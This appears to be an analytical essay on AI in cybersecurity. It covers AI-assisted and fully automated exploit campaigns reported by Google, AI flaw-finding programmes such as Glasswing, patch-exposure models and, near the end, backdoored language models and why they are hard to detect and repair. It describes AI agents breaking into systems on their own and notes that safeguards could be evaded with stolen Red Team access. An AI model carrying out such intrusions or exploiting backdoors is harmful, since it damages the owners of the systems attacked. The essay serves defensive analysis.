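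The script contained long teaching comments, neat help menus and an invented severity score, all typical of code from a language model, which is good evidence that a model wrote it. Google also has high confidence that a model helped to find the flaw, but the evidence for this is weaker. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that trusted something it should not have. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because they look for crashes and dangerous inputs. A language model can find them by comparing what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended, but so can a careful person. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

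Other groups used AI on a larger scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that a criminal who had broken into a cloud account used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass password-stealing campaign in under six hours.

In November, Google described a system that went from finding a flaw to breaking in by itself. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts named it exploit_agent. It combines several agents and language models, and continuously compares the code of widely used programs before and after each patch to work out what flaw was fixed. If a new version checks the length of a file name, for example, the old version probably mishandles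 long ones. The system then drafts an exploit and launches it.

Exploiting a flaw that has already been patched is easier than discovering an unknown one, but it works only on machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also describes the flaws as already patched.

Investigators found data from victims on the attackers' server, which is the evidence that the system worked. The data pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Otto gives no number of victims or success rate, so it is hard to judge how effective the system was. The investigators also found scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing hidden remote access. One script removed rival attackers' access.

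Google's claim that no human was in the loop applies to the intrusion itself. People still built the system, and a configuration file in Russian showed the user where to enter keys for the AI models. The attack was nevertheless more autonomous than a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work but the hackers approved the main steps. Whether the French attacks were the first of their kind depends on the definition. Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during the summer, though apparently without aiming at specific targets. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the findings together with the company's own AI defence product. Because Google has a commercial interest, confirmation from another company would be useful.

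Cisco Talos made a more cautious claim in August about a group it calls UAT-10147. According to ReversingLabs, the group attacks government, media, technology and gaming organisations for money and uses AI agents to coordinate its attacks. Talos researcher Joey Chen described this as a shift "toward semiautonomous offensive orchestration". "Semiautonomous" implies that people are still involved, so the case is evidence that AI is doing more of the work across a range of targets, but not that it can do all of it.

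Much of what attackers produce with AI doesn't work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were useless and probably AI-generated, according to Otto. But attackers lose little when an exploit fails, and they may need only a few that work.

Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is large, but it covers a single month, and the count includes only detected attacks. It also doesn't show how often attackers used AI to find the flaws.

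### Automated repair before Mythos

The best baseline for automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers had planted these flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code.

The systems found 54 (86%) of the planted flaws and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

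Because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted, they could calculate what share the systems missed. This is impossible for ordinary software, where the total number of flaws is unknown. The organisers could also test the patches automatically, whereas the maintainer of a real program (the person or team responsible for it) must be willing to accept a patch.

Google and OpenAI have used AI systems to find and fix flaws in real software projects. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers already knew about and might have been about to exploit. In the six months to October 2025, CodeMender contributed 72 human-reviewed security fixes to open-source projects.

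OpenAI's Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects in October 2025. OpenAI later renamed it Codex Security and reported in March 2026 that it had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and flagged 792 critical problems and 10,561 high-severity ones. These counts aren't directly comparable to CodeMender's 72 fixes, because flagged problems still have to be fixed.

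### How much Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly.

Outsiders disagree about how exceptional Mythos was. The research group Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The two views are compatible because a model can be much better at exploiting flaws without being much better at finding them.

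Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the newer model is better at finding flaws, but Mozilla may also have searched longer or in parts of the code it had not examined before.

Getting better at writing exploits helps defenders as well as attackers. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how dangerous it is, which helps a developer decide what to fix first. Unfortunately, writing one is also the hardest part of an attacker's job.

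### Found, confirmed, fixed and installed

About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software during the first month of Glasswing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Only some of the partners answered the survey behind this figure, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large.

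Outsiders can't check the partners' results. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own software without the flaws appearing in Anthropic's public records. The partner programme may therefore have produced most of the benefit, but there is little public evidence for this.

The records for open-source software are much more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for flaws that Claude models have found there.

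| Stage | Number at 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |
| Patches that users installed | Unknown |

The rows are not a strict sequence. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic and its reviewers have not yet reported many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity.

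Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. The last row matters most to users, but nobody has a number for it. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The confirmation rate of 94.2% covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms had reviewed. It also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and those that maintainers consider not worth fixing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 26 August as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. By November, reviewers had examined 1,368 more candidates, but the number confirmed had risen by 1,433. New reviews alone can't explain that, so Anthropic must have reclassified some earlier findings or changed how it counts them.

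Severity ratings are even less reliable. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

### The dispute over the fixes

In November, Garrity's company, VulnCheck, published a harsher assessment. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with just 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while Anthropic's separate summary counts 629 fixes. The ledger is supposed to show the status of every flaw Anthropic has reported, so the gap casts some doubt on both numbers.

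The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over roughly the same two months, the patch count in Anthropic's summary rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds and part rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures, which seems right.

Even the more favourable figure leaves a large backlog. With 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched and about 208 new patches every two months, maintainers would need more than three years to catch up if no new reports arrived. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong and many were recent. But the models produced nearly 12,000 new candidates in the same two months.

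VulnCheck also stresses that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence against the claim that such flaws are dangerous. But exploitation would also be rare if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first, so the number doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had found them.

The criticism about maintainers' time is more convincing. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had to read 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, and they published their responses. They had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic acknowledges that several maintainers have asked it to slow down, and that many also receive large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people.

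Companies patch flaws faster when they repair their own code. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in about three weeks, partly because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it is now trying to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes its offer of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but maintainers still have to check whether the patches break something else.

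### How long a machine stays exposed

A simple model shows why installation matters so much. Count the days from the release of a patch. If attackers have a working exploit after $t_e$ days and the owner installs the patch after $t_i$ days, the machine is exposed for

$$E=\max(0,\;t_i-t_e)$$

days. With installation after 90 days and an exploit after 5, the exposure is 85 days. If AI cuts the time to write an exploit to one day, exposure rises to 89 days. If the owner then installs the patch after 30 days instead of 90, it falls to 29.

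Google's Mandiant division found that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its patch was released, down from 32 days in the previous two years. Five days is therefore a realistic figure for the period before AI agents. It is already short compared with 90 days, so attackers have little left to gain from speed alone.

The 90-day figure is plausible too. The software industry's custom of publishing a flaw's details 90 days after its discovery sets a deadline for developers and doesn't measure how quickly users install patches. Verizon's annual security report for 2024 is a better check, and found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. If they had kept patching at a steady rate, the average would have been about 79 days. But about 8% of the flaws were still open after a year, compared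 with 1% at a steady rate, so the true average was probably higher. Ninety days is therefore a reasonable round number for the average, though many machines stay exposed for much longer.

AI may do more harm by increasing the number of flaws that attackers exploit than by making each attack faster. Suppose a company's software receives patches for 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit a share $s$ of them. If each exploited flaw leaves the company exposed for an average of $E$ days, the total exposure is $1{,}000\,s\,E$ days. The shares in the table are illustrative.

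| Share exploited | Days to exploit | Days to install | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 90 | 850 days |
| 1% | 1 | 90 | 890 days |
| 3% | 1 | 90 | 2,670 days |
| 3% | 1 | 30 | 870 days |

Tripling the share of patched flaws that attackers exploit does far more damage than speeding up the exploits, and installing patches three times as quickly roughly offsets the larger share. A system like exploit_agent could increase the share because it can try every patch, including those for flaws that a human attacker would have ignored.

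The model leaves out flaws that the defender doesn't know about. An attacker who exploits a zero-day 20 days before the patch appears has $t_e=-20$, so a machine whose owner installs the patch after 90 days is exposed for 110 days. Faster installation can shorten only the last 90. Shortening the first 20 requires finding the flaw sooner, which is the main argument for Glasswing.

The model also treats every exposed machine as equally easy to attack. An owner can protect an unpatched machine by taking it off the internet or restricting what it can reach, and some flaws are in parts of a program that nobody uses. But installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier, and a hurried patch may create a new flaw. The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches sometimes do this, so owners have some reason to test a patch before installing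 it everywhere.

### What favours defenders

A software company has its own source code, while an attacker may have only the finished program, which is much harder to read. The company also knows what the code is supposed to do and can test a model's suggestions against that. The company's advantage is much smaller for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. The flaw described in Google's May report was in an open-source tool.

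Defenders can also get strong models earlier, or with fewer restrictions. Anthropic tested its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 attack-related tasks. For users without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. For users with "Red Team" access, who are allowed to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. Limiting this help to defenders depends on vetting users and keeping their accounts secure, since anyone who stole a key to a Red Team account would presumably get the same help.

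The best argument for defenders is that a fix is permanent. Once a developer corrects an error, exploits for it stop working as people install the patch, and every attacker has to find another error. If models can find most of the flaws in a program, developers can run the same models before each release and remove those flaws. Anthropic expects this to make software much more secure in the long run. That is plausible for well-funded programs such as Firefox, where the developer found and fixed 271 flaws itself and most copies update automatically.

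### What favours attackers

An attacker needs only one way in. If a developer removes 95 of 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

One flaw is often not enough for an attack to succeed. The exploit that Google reported in May also required a valid password, and a well-designed network has further obstacles behind the first. Even so, removing most flaws may reduce successful attacks by less than people expect, because attackers can still use the flaws that remain.

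Attackers can also check their work more easily than defenders can. An exploit either gives access to the target or fails, so an agent can try hundreds of versions without a person judging any of them. A patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working, and tests can miss a problem that users notice later. False alarms waste maintainers' time, while failed exploits mainly use up computing power, which the attacker may have stolen.

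Many systems never receive a patch. Manufacturers stop supporting old devices, and hospitals and factories may keep using equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. For such machines, $t_i$ is effectively infinite. Each patch for newer versions can increase the risk to these machines, because attackers can study it to find a flaw that the old version may share.

Defenders' early access is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how far open-weight models trail the leading ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April, a comparable open-weight model would have arrived in October or November. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. When it arrives, the developer's safeguards will offer little protection, since users can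 remove them from a model they run themselves.

The value of a head start depends on how many patches people install before it ends. After almost seven months, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws reported to them. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch, which would raise it.

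AI will probably help defenders most where one company writes the software, pays for repairs and can update users' copies itself, and help attackers most where volunteers maintain the code or owners are slow to install patches. Many large organisations depend on both kinds of software, so the same model could make their browsers safer and their older servers easier to attack.

### Why poisoned models are harder to repair

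Developers can usually find the lines that cause a software flaw, change them, and rerun the old exploit to check that it fails. Every user can then install the same patch. Poisoned models have no equivalent repair, because developers usually can't locate a backdoor in the parameters, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove it.

The nearest equivalent to installing a patch is replacing the model. This is quick if somebody has edited a downloaded copy and the original is still available. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to retrain the model, and everyone who fine-tuned it then has to repeat that work on the new version.

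An attacker who planted a backdoor in a model knows how to use it from the first day, so the owner is exposed from the day they start using the model until the day they replace it. Suppose the backdoor takes 200 days to discover and the model takes 30 more to replace. Replacing the model in 10 days instead of 30 cuts the exposure only from 230 days to 210, whereas discovering the backdoor in 50 days cuts it to 80. Detection is therefore more likely to be the slow step for a poisoned model, rather than installation as with patched software.

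AI can help with detection, but is much less dependable at this than at finding ordinary flaws. Even the better agent in Microsoft's test missed 27% of the edited models. A developer who hasn't found the trigger will also find it hard to prove that an alarm is real or that a repair has worked.

Publishing a backdoor's trigger lets owners test their models, but, like publishing a patch, it also gives other attackers a way to exploit anyone still running the old version. Downloaded models don't normally update themselves, so some backdoored copies could remain in use for years.

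The program around an agent is ordinary software, so its developer can add checks on the agent's commands with a routine patch, but the patch would protect only users who install it.
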